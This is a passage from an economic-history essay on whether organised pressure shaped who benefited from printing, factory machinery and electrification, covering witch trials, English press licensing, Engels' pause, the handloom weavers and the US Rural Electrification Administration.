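Europeans had believed in witches for centuries without hunting them on a large scale. *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) cites estimates that courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about 45,000. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, published *Malleus maleficarum*, the first printed handbook for witch-hunters. It described witches as a satanic conspiracy against Christian society and told judges how to convict them, using torture and hearsay if necessary. Printers had produced 28 editions by 1650.

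To test whether the book spread the trials, Doten-Snitker and colleagues recorded when each of 553 Central European cities held its first one. The odds that a city would hold its first trial were 29.7% higher when nearly three editions had appeared in the previous ten years than when about one had, which was the average. The plausible range for that increase runs from about 3% to 73%, and the researchers call the association modest. Because the number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, the association could reflect anything else that was changing across the region. Cities near the places that printed the book did not start sooner, though one might expect them to have done so if the book was responsible. The researchers reply that books travel, and that nobody knows where most copies went. Trials in neighbouring cities predicted a city's first trial much more strongly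 than recent editions did.

Printing probably made witch hunts easier to copy, but it was not enough to start them. Printers had set up in 56 Italian cities by 1500, more than in any other country in Dittmar's data, yet Leeson and Russ (2018), in *Witch Trials*, count Italy, with Spain and Portugal, among the countries that largely avoided witch trials. They also found that 60% of the people tried in the main period, from about 1520 to 1700, faced prosecution between 1560 and 1630, a peak that began more than 70 years after Kramer's book appeared. They attribute the trials to competition between Catholics and Protestants for followers. Nobody can say how many of the 45,000 deaths printing caused.

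Opponents of the witch trials used the press as well. The physician Johann Weyer published an attack on them in 1563 and the Jesuit Friedrich Spee another in 1631, but trials continued for decades after each. The accused had almost no leverage, and many of their neighbours saw the trials as protection against harm.

Print's role in the religious wars is harder to measure and may matter more. Presses in Protestant cities concentrated on propaganda. Dittmar argues that economists can't treat the wars as unrelated to printing, since print was critical to the spread of the Reformation. During the Thirty Years War (1618–1648), parts of north-eastern Germany lost as much as 30% of their population, and the output of German presses fell by about 80%. Between 1500 and 1800, German cities with early presses grew more slowly than those without. Some of this fighting would have happened anyway, since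 rulers had many other reasons to go to war, and the followers of Jan Hus had fought a religious war in Bohemia before Gutenberg printed anything.

### Steering for control

The Church was at first among the printers' best customers. It ordered liturgical books, indulgences and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. The authorities became stricter once Luther's works began to sell. In 1521 the imperial assembly banned his works throughout the Holy Roman Empire. Christian History Institute's *Preachers and printers* recounts the case of Hergot, a printer whose press had published a tract calling for a classless society. Duke Georg of Saxony ordered his arrest in 1527, and the authorities in Leipzig executed him. Francis I of France briefly banned all printing in 1535, after Protestants put up posters attacking the Mass. The papacy issued its first general Index of Forbidden Books in 1559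 and did not abolish the Index until 1966.

Such controls worked best where one authority could enforce them. Luther's publications had sold over 300,000 copies by 1520. The ban of 1521 had little effect in an empire of many princes and 65 imperial cities, some of which sympathised with him.

People often cite the Ottoman Empire as the place where control of printing succeeded, but historians disagree about how much of the traditional account to believe. In that account, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485, Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and Muslims in the empire had no press for Turkish books until İbrahim Müteferrika obtained permission in 1727. No one has found the text of either decree, the story rests on reports by European writers, and Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the 1490s. Sceptics attribute the delay more to low demand, which copyists already met, and to the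 difficulty of setting Arabic script in type.

### Why English licensing ended

England controlled printing through a trade monopoly. In 1557 the Crown gave the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, almost the sole right to print, and in return the Company searched for illegal presses. The Licensing Act of 1662 required a licence before publication, capped the number of master printers at twenty and confined printing to London, York and the universities of Oxford and Cambridge. These controls helped the government censor publications and protected the Company's members from competitors.

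The Act was temporary, and in 1695 the House of Commons refused to renew it. The poet John Milton had argued for unlicensed printing on principle in 1644, without success. The arguments that worked in 1695 were more practical. The philosopher John Locke, who advised a friend in the Commons, complained that editions of the Latin classics were expensive and badly made. The Commons' list of reasons included the Company's monopoly, foreign books held up at the customs house and officers' power to search homes. Ministers tried several times to bring licensing back, but Parliament could not agree on a bill.

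Printers soon opened shops in provincial towns, and London had a daily newspaper by 1702. The government could still prosecute authors and printers for seditious libel, and it began taxing newspapers in 1712.

The lapse also removed the Stationers' legal protection against copying. They asked Parliament to restore licensing and, when that failed, argued that copying discouraged authors from writing. The Statute of Anne, in force from 1710, gave the author of a new book, or anyone who bought the rights, the sole right to print it for 14 years, and for another 14 if the author was still alive. Books already in print got 21 years. Before that, in practice, only members of the Company had held this right, and it had lasted indefinitely. The leading London booksellers kept claiming perpetual rights until the House of Lords ruled against them in 1774.

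### How much of the benefit was steered

According to estimates that Dittmar cites, English book prices fell steeply between 1450 and 1530, then stayed at about a third of their old level until the late 1700s. The fall therefore came before the Stationers got their charter, and the end of licensing and the new copyright law made no obvious difference to prices for decades. Dutch prices halved again between 1500 and 1800. Censorship in the Dutch Republic was patchy because each town largely governed itself. English controls may therefore have kept books expensive, although the two sets of figures come from different researchers and the countries differed in other ways.

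Pressure probably caused only a small part of what most people had gained from printing by 1710. Cheap books came from the technology itself and from a trade that almost anyone with enough capital could enter. The main exception is the schools, which cities founded some 70 years or more after Gutenberg's first press. In England, readers benefited in 1695 largely because they and the Stationers' rivals happened to want the same thing, and only 138 years after the Company received its charter. Up to 1710, authorities usually helped readers most by leaving printers alone or by failing to control them. The case for pressure would be stronger with a later end date, which would bring in mass schooling and cheap newspapers.

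## Did workers share in the gains from steam and factory machines?

Between 1780 and 1840, the output of the average British worker rose by 46%, but real wages (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named this gap after Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, who described the misery of England's factory towns in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, by contrast, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. On these figures, workers waited about two generations for a share of the gains. Whether social or institutional pressure contributed to the later rise in wages depends partly on why they had lagged, which economic historians still dispute.

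### Why wages lagged

Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to a shortage of capital. New machines made investment more profitable, and the share of national income going to profits rose from about 20% in the late 1700s to over 40% by the middle of the next century. Property owners saved part of these profits and invested them in more machines and buildings. Once there was enough capital to match the new techniques, wages rose in step with output. In this account the pause ended by itself. Allen's model includes no unions or voters, yet it tracks wages well. If the model is right, strikes for higher pay might have prolonged the shortage, since the money would have come out of the profits that paid for investment.

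Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, doubts that the gap was so large. He calculates that Allen's method should give 39% growth in output per worker, not 46%. He also finds that pay rose by 27% between 1770 and 1840 when adjusted for the prices of what workers bought. But measuring workers' share of national income requires adjusting pay for the prices of everything the country produced, including exported cotton cloth, which was getting much cheaper. Adjusted that way, pay rose by 40%, close to the 44% rise in output per worker. Labour's share of income fell slightly in the late 1700s but was higher in 1860 (60%) than in 1800 (56%), and profits grew mainly at the expense of landlords' rents.

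If Crafts is right, wages grew slowly mostly because productivity did, and employers had not taken a share that workers could win back. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Its greatest effect came in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, nearly 100 years after James Watt's patent.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, argue that extremely fast population growth in England after 1760 held wages down while better techniques pushed them up. When more people work the same land, each extra worker adds less. To measure how much less, they used the Black Death of 1348, which killed so many people that wages rose without any improvement in technology. The pressure on wages after 1760 eased as coal and steam made production less dependent on land. They estimate that land's influence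 on output fell by roughly half between 1760 and 1860. Crafts makes the related point that population growth on this scale would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries.

In all of these explanations, the pause in wage growth could end without social or institutional pressure, and the dates support them. Historians broadly agree that real wages were growing steadily by the late 1830s, when unions had few legal rights and hardly any working men could vote. But the national average can rise even while workers in one trade are ruined, and it doesn't measure working hours, disease or who controlled the work.

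### How output can rise while pay falls

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give power a much larger role. They set out their theory in their book *Power and Progress* (2023) and more briefly in a 2024 article, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. They argue that raising output per worker does not always raise wages. Economists often assume that it does, a belief Acemoglu and Johnson call the "productivity bandwagon". But an employer deciding whether to hire looks at what one more worker would add, which economists call marginal productivity. Automation, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do, can raise average output per worker while reducing what an extra worker adds.

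Suppose a merchant employs ten handloom weavers, who make 120 yards of cloth a day. An eleventh would add 10 yards, so each weaver's daily wage is worth 10 yards. The weavers get 100 yards in all and the merchant keeps 20. He then rents power looms. Ten workers now make 300 yards, an average of 30 each instead of 12. But the looms do most of the weaving, so an eleventh worker could only help tie broken threads and would add just 6 yards. Because many unemployed weavers want jobs, the wage falls to 6 yards. The workers now get 60 yards out of 300. If the looms cost the merchant 140 yards a day, he keeps 100, five times as much as before.

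New tasks could reverse the fall in wages. Suppose cheap cloth leads somebody to open a printing works, where each extra worker adds the value of 14 yards. If the printing works needs enough people, the mill must pay about 14 yards to keep anyone. Bargaining could also raise wages. The merchant loses 6 yards if one worker walks out, but all 300 if ten strike together. He would do better to pay them 12 each and keep 40 than to shut the mill. The strike will fail, though, if the unemployed weavers take the jobs. And at 12 yards each the merchant would prefer a smaller workforce, so the union has to defend jobs as well as pay.

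Acemoglu and Johnson also accept that automation can expand an industry, or related ones, so much that employers want more workers. But they think workers share in the gains only if they have both technology that makes their labour more valuable and the countervailing power to claim part of the proceeds.

### The handloom weavers

Machine spinning hurt some cotton workers and helped others. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. By about 1795 machines had reduced this to 300 hours. Many hand spinners lost their work, but the cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, and handloom weavers did very well until about 1800. By some accounts they could earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Weaving was easy to learn and took little money to start, so thousands of people joined the trade, including many former spinners.

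The average weekly wage of handloom weavers then fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. A parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a week's earnings would buy. The average across the four foods fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds by 1818–1825. Few weavers could move into factories, which had about 11,000 weaving jobs in 1820, against 240,000 handloom weavers. Factory owners also preferred to hire women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control.

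Much of the fall in handloom weavers' pay before 1820 seems to have come from overcrowding in a trade that was easy to learn, since the number of weavers rose by about 30% between 1806 and 1820. The power loom is usually blamed, but it probably did not cause most of this early fall. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, and the early models were hardly faster than a handloom. Power looms later made recovery impossible. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two of them could do up to fifteen times the work of a cottage weaver, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms. According to Crafts, only 43,000 handloom weavers remained in 1850.

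The weavers petitioned Parliament repeatedly, and when that failed they joined the campaign for a wider vote. In August 1819 the authorities used force to break up a meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester, killing several, an event known as the Peterloo Massacre. Despite their numbers and visible grievance, the weavers had very little leverage, because fewer than one man in ten could vote, the law did not let workers bargain collectively, and mill owners needed weavers less each year.

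David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, changed his mind about machinery. In 1817 he rejected an argument by the writer John Barton that machines could reduce the demand for labour, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that they did not. But in 1821 he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to his *Principles of Political Economy*, where he wrote that his opinions had undergone "a considerable change". If machines could do all the work that people did, he wrote in a letter that year, "there would be no demand for labor". Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers' distress persuaded him, since he sat on the parliamentary committee on poor relief. That is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. The economic historian Joel Mokyr reads the chapter as a milder concession, in which higher productivity still increases the demand for labour in the long run.

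### What the reforms achieved

Parliament passed the first Factory Act with serious enforcement in 1833, more than 60 years after Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine. EBSCO's *Factory Act* reports that the law barred most textile mills from employing children under nine. Those aged nine to thirteen could work at most eight hours a day and had to spend at least two hours at school. The act also provided for inspectors who could enter any factory and were less open to local influence because the national government appointed them. Over the following years, the number of children in textile factories fell from 56,000 to 33,000, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Factory Acts*.

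The fall in child labour did not last. The Economic History Society's *Child labour in cotton factories during the Industrial Revolution* reports that nearly 60,000 children under 13 still worked in textile factories in 1851. Clark Nardinelli, an economic historian quoted in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 4165* (2023), concluded that technology reduced the demand for child labour and rising incomes reduced the supply, so the Acts did not cause the long-term decline. Two surveys of cotton mills partly support him. Children made up about two-thirds of the workers on powered machines in 1788, and 43% of mill workers were under 18 in 1835, before the Act had taken full effect.

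Others dispute how early the decline began. *Child labour and industrialization* (You 2025) contrasts Nardinelli with Jane Humphries, who used working-class autobiographies and found that child labour intensified during the central decades of the Industrial Revolution. The economist Carolyn Tuttle cites the historian Ivy Pinchbeck's 1930 argument that hours and conditions in the older cottage industries had been just as bad as in the mills. The 1833 Act probably kept some children out of the mills for several years and shortened the working day for others. It changed how owners could use their machines, so it counts as steering, but higher family incomes and the compulsory schooling that began in the 1870s may have done more to end child labour.

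There is better evidence that labour law affected wages. Parliament lifted its general ban on unions in 1824 and gave them a secure legal status in 1871, but until 1875 an employee who left a job in breach of contract was committing a crime. *Working time, dinner time, serving time* finds that this body of law became harsher on workers between 1750 and 1850, with stricter enforcement and more imprisonment. In *Coercive contract enforcement*, Naidu and Yuchtman (2013) found that prosecutions increased when higher prices for textiles, iron or coal increased employers' demand for labour. Apparently, workers were leaving for better offers and employers used the courts to stop them. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in counties where there had been more prosecutions.

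That comparison is more convincing than a rise in the national average, because general growth would have raised wages in the other counties too. The counties with many prosecutions may still have differed in some other way that helped wages. Unions had campaigned for the change, so this is a fairly good example of organised pressure raising workers' pay. The campaign removed a law that had kept wages down but did not change the machines.

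By 1875 real wages had been rising for some forty years, so neither the repeal nor the 1871 Act can explain why the pause ended. They may help explain why real wages later grew faster than output per worker. On Allen's figures, real wages grew by 1.6% a year between 1860 and 1900 and output per worker by only 1.0%, as one would expect if workers were bargaining more effectively. But cheap American grain also lowered the price of bread after 1870, which would have raised real wages even without unions.

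The wider franchise also came too late to explain the Factory Act of 1833 or the first three decades of rising pay. The Reform Act of 1832 left out most workers, and Parliament gave the vote to many working men only in 1867 in towns and 1884 in the countryside. The labour laws of 1871 and 1875 came soon after the 1867 extension, so politicians were probably courting the new voters.

Sanitation was the reform that growth was least likely to deliver by itself, because a family could not buy a sewer with its higher wages. In parts of Manchester, 33 privies served 7,095 people. Acemoglu and Johnson cite Mokyr's judgement that living conditions in cities were bad, and perhaps getting worse, until at least the 1850s, well after wages had begun to rise. Parliament allowed towns to set up boards of health in 1848 and in 1875 made local authorities responsible for sewers and water.

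The clearest evidence that clean water saved lives comes from London. During the cholera epidemic of 1854, the physician John Snow compared houses in the same districts that bought water from two companies. One took its water from a stretch of the Thames full of sewage, and the other had recently moved its intake upstream. The death rate was more than eight times as high among the first company's customers. An Act of 1852 had already ordered companies to stop drawing household water from the tidal Thames by 1855. One company had moved before the deadline, so the law was not solely responsible for the change, but it forced the slower companies to follow.

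### The argument over *Power and Progress*

Acemoglu and Johnson accept that technology eventually improved people's lives. "We are greatly better off than our ancestors," they write in a passage quoted by MIT Sloan, but they argue that this took a struggle. They also write that machines "did not raise worker incomes for almost a hundred years", a line quoted in Loungani's (2023) review for the International Monetary Fund. That goes too far as a statement about wages, because they accept in their own 2024 article that wages were rising by the late 1830s, about sixty years after the first spinning factories.

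Pierre Lemieux, reviewing the book for the Cato Institute, objects that many workers gained much sooner. He relies on the historian Emma Griffin, who argues that steady factory jobs put more food on the table and let people in towns marry younger by the end of the 1700s. These gains were possible even with flat wage rates, because a labourer who works more weeks a year earns more. But Acemoglu and Johnson cite later work in which Griffin found that higher wages for men did not always reach their families and that hunger was common in industrial districts.

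Johnson answered a similar objection in *Simon Johnson on Banking, Technology, and Prosperity (Ep. 179)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2023). The host, economist Tyler Cowen, cited a paper by Mokyr showing that wages rose fairly quickly in the industrial areas. Johnson granted that some people gained in some places, but pointed to life in Manchester in the 1830s and to children in coal mines in the 1840s. He saw little gain in overall living standards until after the 1850s. His defence is reasonable, but it moves the argument from wages to health and working conditions, where the case for reform is stronger.

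The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review*, criticises the examples in Acemoglu and Johnson's book. The book lists artificial fertiliser among inventions that brought "nothing like shared prosperity", because the same chemistry went into weapons, although by common estimates the fertiliser feeds about half of humanity. Smith also notes that wages soared in China while it made most of the world's clothes on descendants of the power loom, and that incomes in Bangladesh have tripled since 1990. These gains are consistent with Acemoglu and Johnson's theory, since both countries sold to enormous foreign markets and their factories kept hiring. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that workers must organise before they can gain, because China had neither independent unions nor competitive elections.

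Smith's other explanation for stagnant wages, which Crafts also gives, is that productivity was growing slowly too. In the interview with Cowen, Johnson offered a partial answer for recent decades. He said firms sometimes adopt technology that replaces workers without raising productivity much, such as supermarket self-checkouts, which Acemoglu and a co-author call "so-so" technology. That could explain why wages and productivity stagnate together, but it doesn't fit cotton well, because machines there raised output per worker enormously.

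Smith's most damaging complaint is that the book contains no case of a union or government getting a company to choose a different technology for the workers' sake. The Factory Acts limited who could tend the machines and for how long, and from 1844 they required some safety measures, but they don't quite qualify because they did not lead inventors to build machines that needed more people. Daniel Sarewitz makes the same point from the left in *Economists Being Economists*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He reads the book's own evidence as showing that firms adopt worker-friendly technology when scarce labour and organised workers force them to, and he credits higher wages to political fights such as strikes.

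Another dispute is about what counts as power. Smith thinks the book stretches the word by applying it to persuasion as well as force. In a post quoted by New Savanna's *Power, Persuasion, and Influence in The Valley* (2024), the political scientist Henry Farrell replied that some kinds of people are systematically more likely to be heard, and that this is an inequality of power even if luck plays a part. The weavers' unanswered petitions fit his description well.

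The economist Dean Baker, writing for the Center for Economic and Policy Research, agrees with the main idea of Acemoglu and Johnson's book but thinks it doesn't go far enough. He says they treat the flow of income to the rich as the natural result of markets and technology, which society then has to correct. Baker argues that governments create much of that flow through patents, copyright, protection for well-paid professions and favourable rules for banks. Cotton spinners made a similar complaint to Parliament in 1780, saying that small spinning jennies belonged to the poor but "the Patent Machines are generally in the Hands of the Rich". Mill owners also agreed not to hire workers who had quit a neighbouring mill, and nobody prosecuted them, while workers could go to prison for leaving. Because employers were already applying considerable pressure, wages in those years do not show what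 a factory worker would have earned without any.

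## How did electricity reach most people?

Power companies began selling electricity in the early 1880s, mostly to businesses and rich households. By 1930 nearly nine in ten nonfarm homes in America had it, but only about one in ten farms did. The federal government began lending money for rural lines in 1935, and twenty years later 95% of farms had power. This is probably the strongest case for steering with any general-purpose technology, because private companies had considered serving farms and turned most of them down.

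Most Americans, however, did not live on farms and had electricity before the lending began. Econ Focus' *Electrifying Rural America* (2020) describes how larger power stations made each unit of electricity cheaper, inventors found new uses for it, and companies hurried in the 1920s to claim territory before their rivals did. So electricity seems to have spread in the cities much as refrigerators did on the imaginary island where the maker cut their price without being forced to.

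### Why companies would not build rural lines

A mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only about three in the country, according to a 1925 trade magazine quoted in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017). Companies put the cost of a rural line at up to $2,000 a mile. In 1923 their trade association supervised construction of twelve lines to 359 families and lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000.

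They also underestimated how much power farmers would use. From late 1923 to early 1928, eight farms at Red Wing, Minnesota, had electricity and free use of household appliances and farm machines. The farms used 50% more electricity than the planners had predicted. The free equipment probably explains much of the difference, since the typical electrified home owned only one major appliance. The experiment therefore suggested that rural lines could be profitable if somebody helped farmers buy appliances and machines.

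The economic historian John Neufeld, cited in Econ Focus, adds that power companies had little reason to hurry. By the 1930s, large holding companies owned many of them, and competition for new territory had weakened. A power company that ignored the farms outside a town could expect them to still be unserved ten years later.

### Lending to farmers' cooperatives

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935, as part of a public works programme to relieve the Depression. At first the agency hoped that private companies would build the lines. The companies proposed a plan that exceeded the agency's $100 million budget and still left out many farms. Most then declined its loans because they believed they could not profit at the rates it would let them charge.

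The REA turned to cooperatives, non-profit companies that belonged to their customers and gave each member one vote. Kitchens and Fishback (2013), in *Flip the Switch*, report that cooperatives received 90% of the money. To get a line, farmers marked its route on a county map, found a company that would sell them power wholesale, and applied for a loan. Each member paid $5 to join. The REA lent for 25 years at about 3% interest, when similar loans usually cost 6%, and members repaid the loans through their electricity bills. A typical loan of $230,000 paid for 250 miles of line serving about 800 customers, three-quarters of them farms.

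Most cooperatives still had to buy their power from the private companies, which could have ruined them by charging too much. The REA therefore refused to lend until a cooperative had secured a low wholesale price, about one cent per kilowatt-hour. If no company would agree to that, the REA could finance a power station for the cooperative. These stations accounted for only 3.7% of the loans, but the threat of building them gave farmers bargaining power they had lacked as individual customers.

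Companies fought back, and some sent representatives to farmers' meetings to ask loaded questions about what would happen if the cooperative defaulted. A member stood to lose only the $5 fee, but the fear delayed some cooperatives and prevented others.

The REA changed the technology as well as the financing. Its engineers doubled the distance between poles, left off bulky hardware and had crews build lines as if on an assembly line. The cost fell from $2,000 a mile to $850. With three customers to a mile, a $2,000 line costs $667 per customer, or about $52 a year when repaid over 25 years at 6%. At $850 a mile the payment drops to $22, and lowering the interest rate to 3% brings it down to $16. On these figures, the cheaper design saved farmers far more than the lower interest rate did.

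Design, price and spread all changed, so this was steering in the full sense. It is less obvious who did the steering, but the push came mostly from the Roosevelt administration, and a Congress with many members from farming districts was presumably glad to fund it. Farmers in North Carolina had explored the idea of cooperatives before 1935 but could not raise the money. Many other farmers distrusted cooperatives because many dairy and other cooperatives had failed in the 1920s, and REA officials had to tour local meetings to persuade them.

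### What farmers gained

By 1940 the new lines had connected more than 956,000 farms, which was more than had got electricity in the 53 years before 1935.

Kitchens and Fishback compared changes over the 1930s across 1,377 thinly populated counties where farmers had borrowed different amounts. They adjusted for other federal spending and for distance from the grid, because the REA favoured places near existing lines, which were cheaper to serve. In the counties that received loans, which averaged $77 per farm, the value of output per farm fell by 5% between 1929 and 1939. Without the loans it would have fallen by about 10%. The loans also accounted for roughly 13% of the fall in infant deaths in those counties, but they had little effect on the economy outside farming.

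Counties with energetic farmers might have formed cooperatives sooner and also coped better with the Depression. Kitchens and Fishback checked for this by looking for the same pattern in the 1920s, before the loans existed, and found none. That makes hidden differences between the counties a less likely explanation, though it can't exclude differences that mattered only in a slump.

Lewis and Severnini followed the effects of electricity for much longer. More than 600 large power stations opened in the United States between 1930 and 1960. Companies built them to supply cities and put them where coal, cooling water or a suitable river was available. A typical station could produce about ten times as much electricity as all the rural customers around it could use. A rural county near a new station was therefore likely to get electricity sooner, for reasons that had little to do with its farms.

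Lewis and Severnini compared 2,162 mostly rural counties as their distance from the nearest power station changed. A fairly large improvement in access (one standard deviation) raised property values by 2% and farm employment by 4%, but wages stayed the same. People were paying more to live there without earning more, which suggests that many of the benefits were in the home. For example, electric pumps saved farm women from walking about a mile a day to fetch water. According to Econ Focus, the published version estimates that a farm household would have given up 24% of its yearly income for electricity. At that value, a line was worth building even where there were only two or three farms per mile.

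Farmers who would gladly have paid for electricity over many years often could not afford the wiring and appliances at the start. This may help explain why companies passed up what would seem a good investment if farmers valued electricity so highly. Federal agencies began to offer credit for wiring and appliances in 1934, and the REA did so too from 1936.

Early access to electricity also had lasting effects. By 2000, counties that had gained most of their access by 1940 had 16% more people than similar counties that had gained it later, even though everyone had power by about 1960. Nearly all of this growth occurred near cities, where early lines had attracted suburbs. Without those lines, most of the suburbs would probably have grown up elsewhere, so the 16% is largely a shift of people between counties, not a national gain. In remote counties the population hardly changed, but farms earned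 more for decades.

These long-run results show the effects of electricity regardless of who built the lines, so the case that pressure mattered depends on what farmers would have had without the REA. The share of farms with power tripled from 3.2% to 10% between 1925 and 1930, so private companies were already extending service to farms before the Depression. They would probably have reached most farms eventually, but the REA got there years earlier, perhaps a decade or more in the poorest areas. It cost taxpayers little because cooperatives repaid almost all of the loans, although, given the risk, the low interest rates were a subsidy worth 18 to 26% of the loans when the REA made them.

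### Did regulating prices help?

Long before the REA, cities and states tried to control their existing electric companies. The companies needed the streets for their wires, so at first each city set terms in a contract called a franchise. Twenty-eight states gave this job to state commissions between 1905 and 1915.

George Stigler and Claire Friedland asked in 1962 whether the commissions had made electricity cheaper. They compared states with and without commissions in the early 1920s, when about a third had none, and allowed for income, urbanisation, fuel prices and hydroelectric power. Prices differed by less than 5%, which could easily have been chance. Sam Peltzman recalls in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that the result startled economists.

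Stigler and Friedland's result was also partly a mistake. They had entered the regulated states in their data as 10 instead of 1, and used common instead of natural logarithms. Both errors made the effect look smaller. When Peltzman corrected them, regulation appeared to have cut prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half, but the estimate was still too imprecise to rule out no effect.

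Gregg Jarrell pointed out another flaw in the comparison in 1978: companies in the states without commissions were still subject to city franchises. He found that the states that adopted commissions early had lower prices to begin with, and that their prices then fell more slowly than elsewhere. To Jarrell this looked like regulatory capture. In *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity* (1995), Upadhyaya and Mixon likewise concluded that regulators responded more to the companies than to their customers.

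There may have been a better reason for slower price cuts. City officials sometimes threatened to let in a competitor unless a company paid them bribes, and investors are reluctant to fund a power station that faces that risk. Hausman and Neufeld (2003), in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*, found that industry leaders embraced state commissions because they had trouble raising capital. In a 2008 article discussed in Knowledge Problem's *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation*, Neufeld argued that the move to state commissions could have left both companies and customers better off.

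Companies should have built more capacity if commissions protected honest investment, but less if companies had captured the commissions, because they would then have kept prices high and sold less electricity. Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract?*, tested these predictions with data from 1902 to 1937 and found that private companies invested substantially less after a state took over regulation.

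That supports the capture theory but does not show that companies were behind the commissions from the start. Knittel (2006), in *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation*, found that states adopted commissions sooner where capacity was short and few homes had power, which suggests that householders wanted them. The companies may have gained influence only afterwards, as in Peltzman's version of the theory. The evidence that commissions served consumers is much weaker than the evidence for the REA. A commission could refuse a price increase but left customers with the same supplier, whereas the REA could finance a new one.

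### Why factories took forty years

History News Network notes that New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet in 1900 there was little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that steam still drove about 80% of factory machinery at that time. The economist Paul David made the delay famous in a 1990 paper on the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current.

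David's explanation is that the old factories still worked. Suppose a steam-powered mill costs $100 a day to run and its building is paid off. An electric mill would cost $70 a day to run, plus $40 a day to pay off its construction. The owner does better to keep the steam engine, even though anyone building a new mill would choose electricity. Replacing the working mill makes sense only once cheaper power brings the electric mill's running costs below $60 a day.

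In the meantime, many owners bought only a few large motors, each turning a shaft that drove a group of old machines. The larger gains from giving every machine its own motor came only with new factories. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that such a factory could be light and single-storey because its walls no longer had to hold up heavy overhead shafts. A manager could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same decade, manufacturers' output relative to the labour and capital they used grew by more than 5% a year, after some thirty years of growth below 1%.

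Institutions had some influence on the timing. David and Wright attribute the fall in electricity prices after about 1914 mainly to larger stations and longer lines, but add that companies could build these regional networks partly because individual towns no longer regulated them. This is hard to reconcile with Lyon and Wilson's finding that state regulation reduced investment. Perhaps companies built fewer stations than they otherwise would have, but made them larger and more efficient.

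Workers shared in the boom. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright link the rise most directly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which the First World War interrupted and Congress then restricted. The restrictions were a political decision unrelated to electricity, and they helped American factory workers at the expense of the Europeans they kept out.

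### Coal smoke

American power stations produced seven times as much electricity in 1962 as in 1938, mostly by burning more coal. Clay, Lewis and Severnini (2016), in *Canary in a Coal Mine*, measured the effect on infants, who are especially sensitive to dirty air. They compared counties within 30 miles of a new coal-fired station with counties 30 to 90 miles away, before and after the station opened. On average, a new station caused 0.6 more infant deaths per 1,000 births each year, an increase of about 2%.

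The harm was concentrated in counties that already had plenty of electricity. Where few homes had power, the main estimates show no clear change in infant deaths, even though the air got just as dirty. In a year-by-year comparison of counties that started with little generating capacity, infant deaths began to fall about two years after a station opened. Electricity probably saved enough infants in these places to offset the deaths from pollution. It brought pumped water and refrigerators, and it replaced smoky kerosene lamps and coal stoves. Hydroelectric stations, which brought the same benefits without the smoke, reduced infant deaths.

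Early additions to coal capacity lowered infant deaths on the whole, but later ones raised them. Once most homes in an area had electricity, another generator could do little more for infants' health, but its smoke was just as harmful. People who remembered how the first power station had helped their town had no obvious reason to suspect that later ones would do harm.

The companies did very little about the smoke. Smokestacks were no taller in 1962 than in 1938, and American experiments with removing sulphur from the smoke began only in the late 1960s. The one improvement was that better transmission lines let companies put larger stations farther from cities. Yet Clay and colleagues calculate that taller smokestacks, fabric filters or earlier hydroelectric dams would each have cost less per infant saved than $1 million, a standard estimate of the value of a life in 1940. Taller smokestacks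 would have been the least satisfactory remedy, since they partly move the pollution to other people.

The United States doubled the number of electrified farms in five years but took several decades to act on smoke from power stations, perhaps because farmers knew they lacked electric light, while parents had no way to trace a baby's death to a power station 20 miles away. Few places measured air pollution before the 1950s. Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1963, some 80 years after the first central stations opened, and set up strong national controls only in 1970. It wrote neither law with carbon dioxide in mind.

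### Votes and power lines in other countries

South Africa offers a closer test of whether political power matters, because the technology and the main supplier stayed the same while the electorate changed. Under apartheid, the state power company Eskom had more generating capacity than it could use. Nearly all white households had electricity, but most black households, whose members could not vote in national elections, did not. In the early 1990s, about a third of all households had electricity. After the first election open to all races, in 1994, the new government promised 2.5 million connections by 2000 and met the target. By the 2001 census, about 70% of households had electric light.

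Eskom began a large programme of connections in 1991, before the 1994 election, probably both because it had spare capacity and because it expected political pressure. By then the government had released Nelson Mandela and legalised his party, so Eskom's managers could see who was likely to govern next. The economist Taryn Dinkelman found that in rural KwaZulu-Natal, electricity raised women's employment within five years, most likely by freeing them from gathering wood and other housework.

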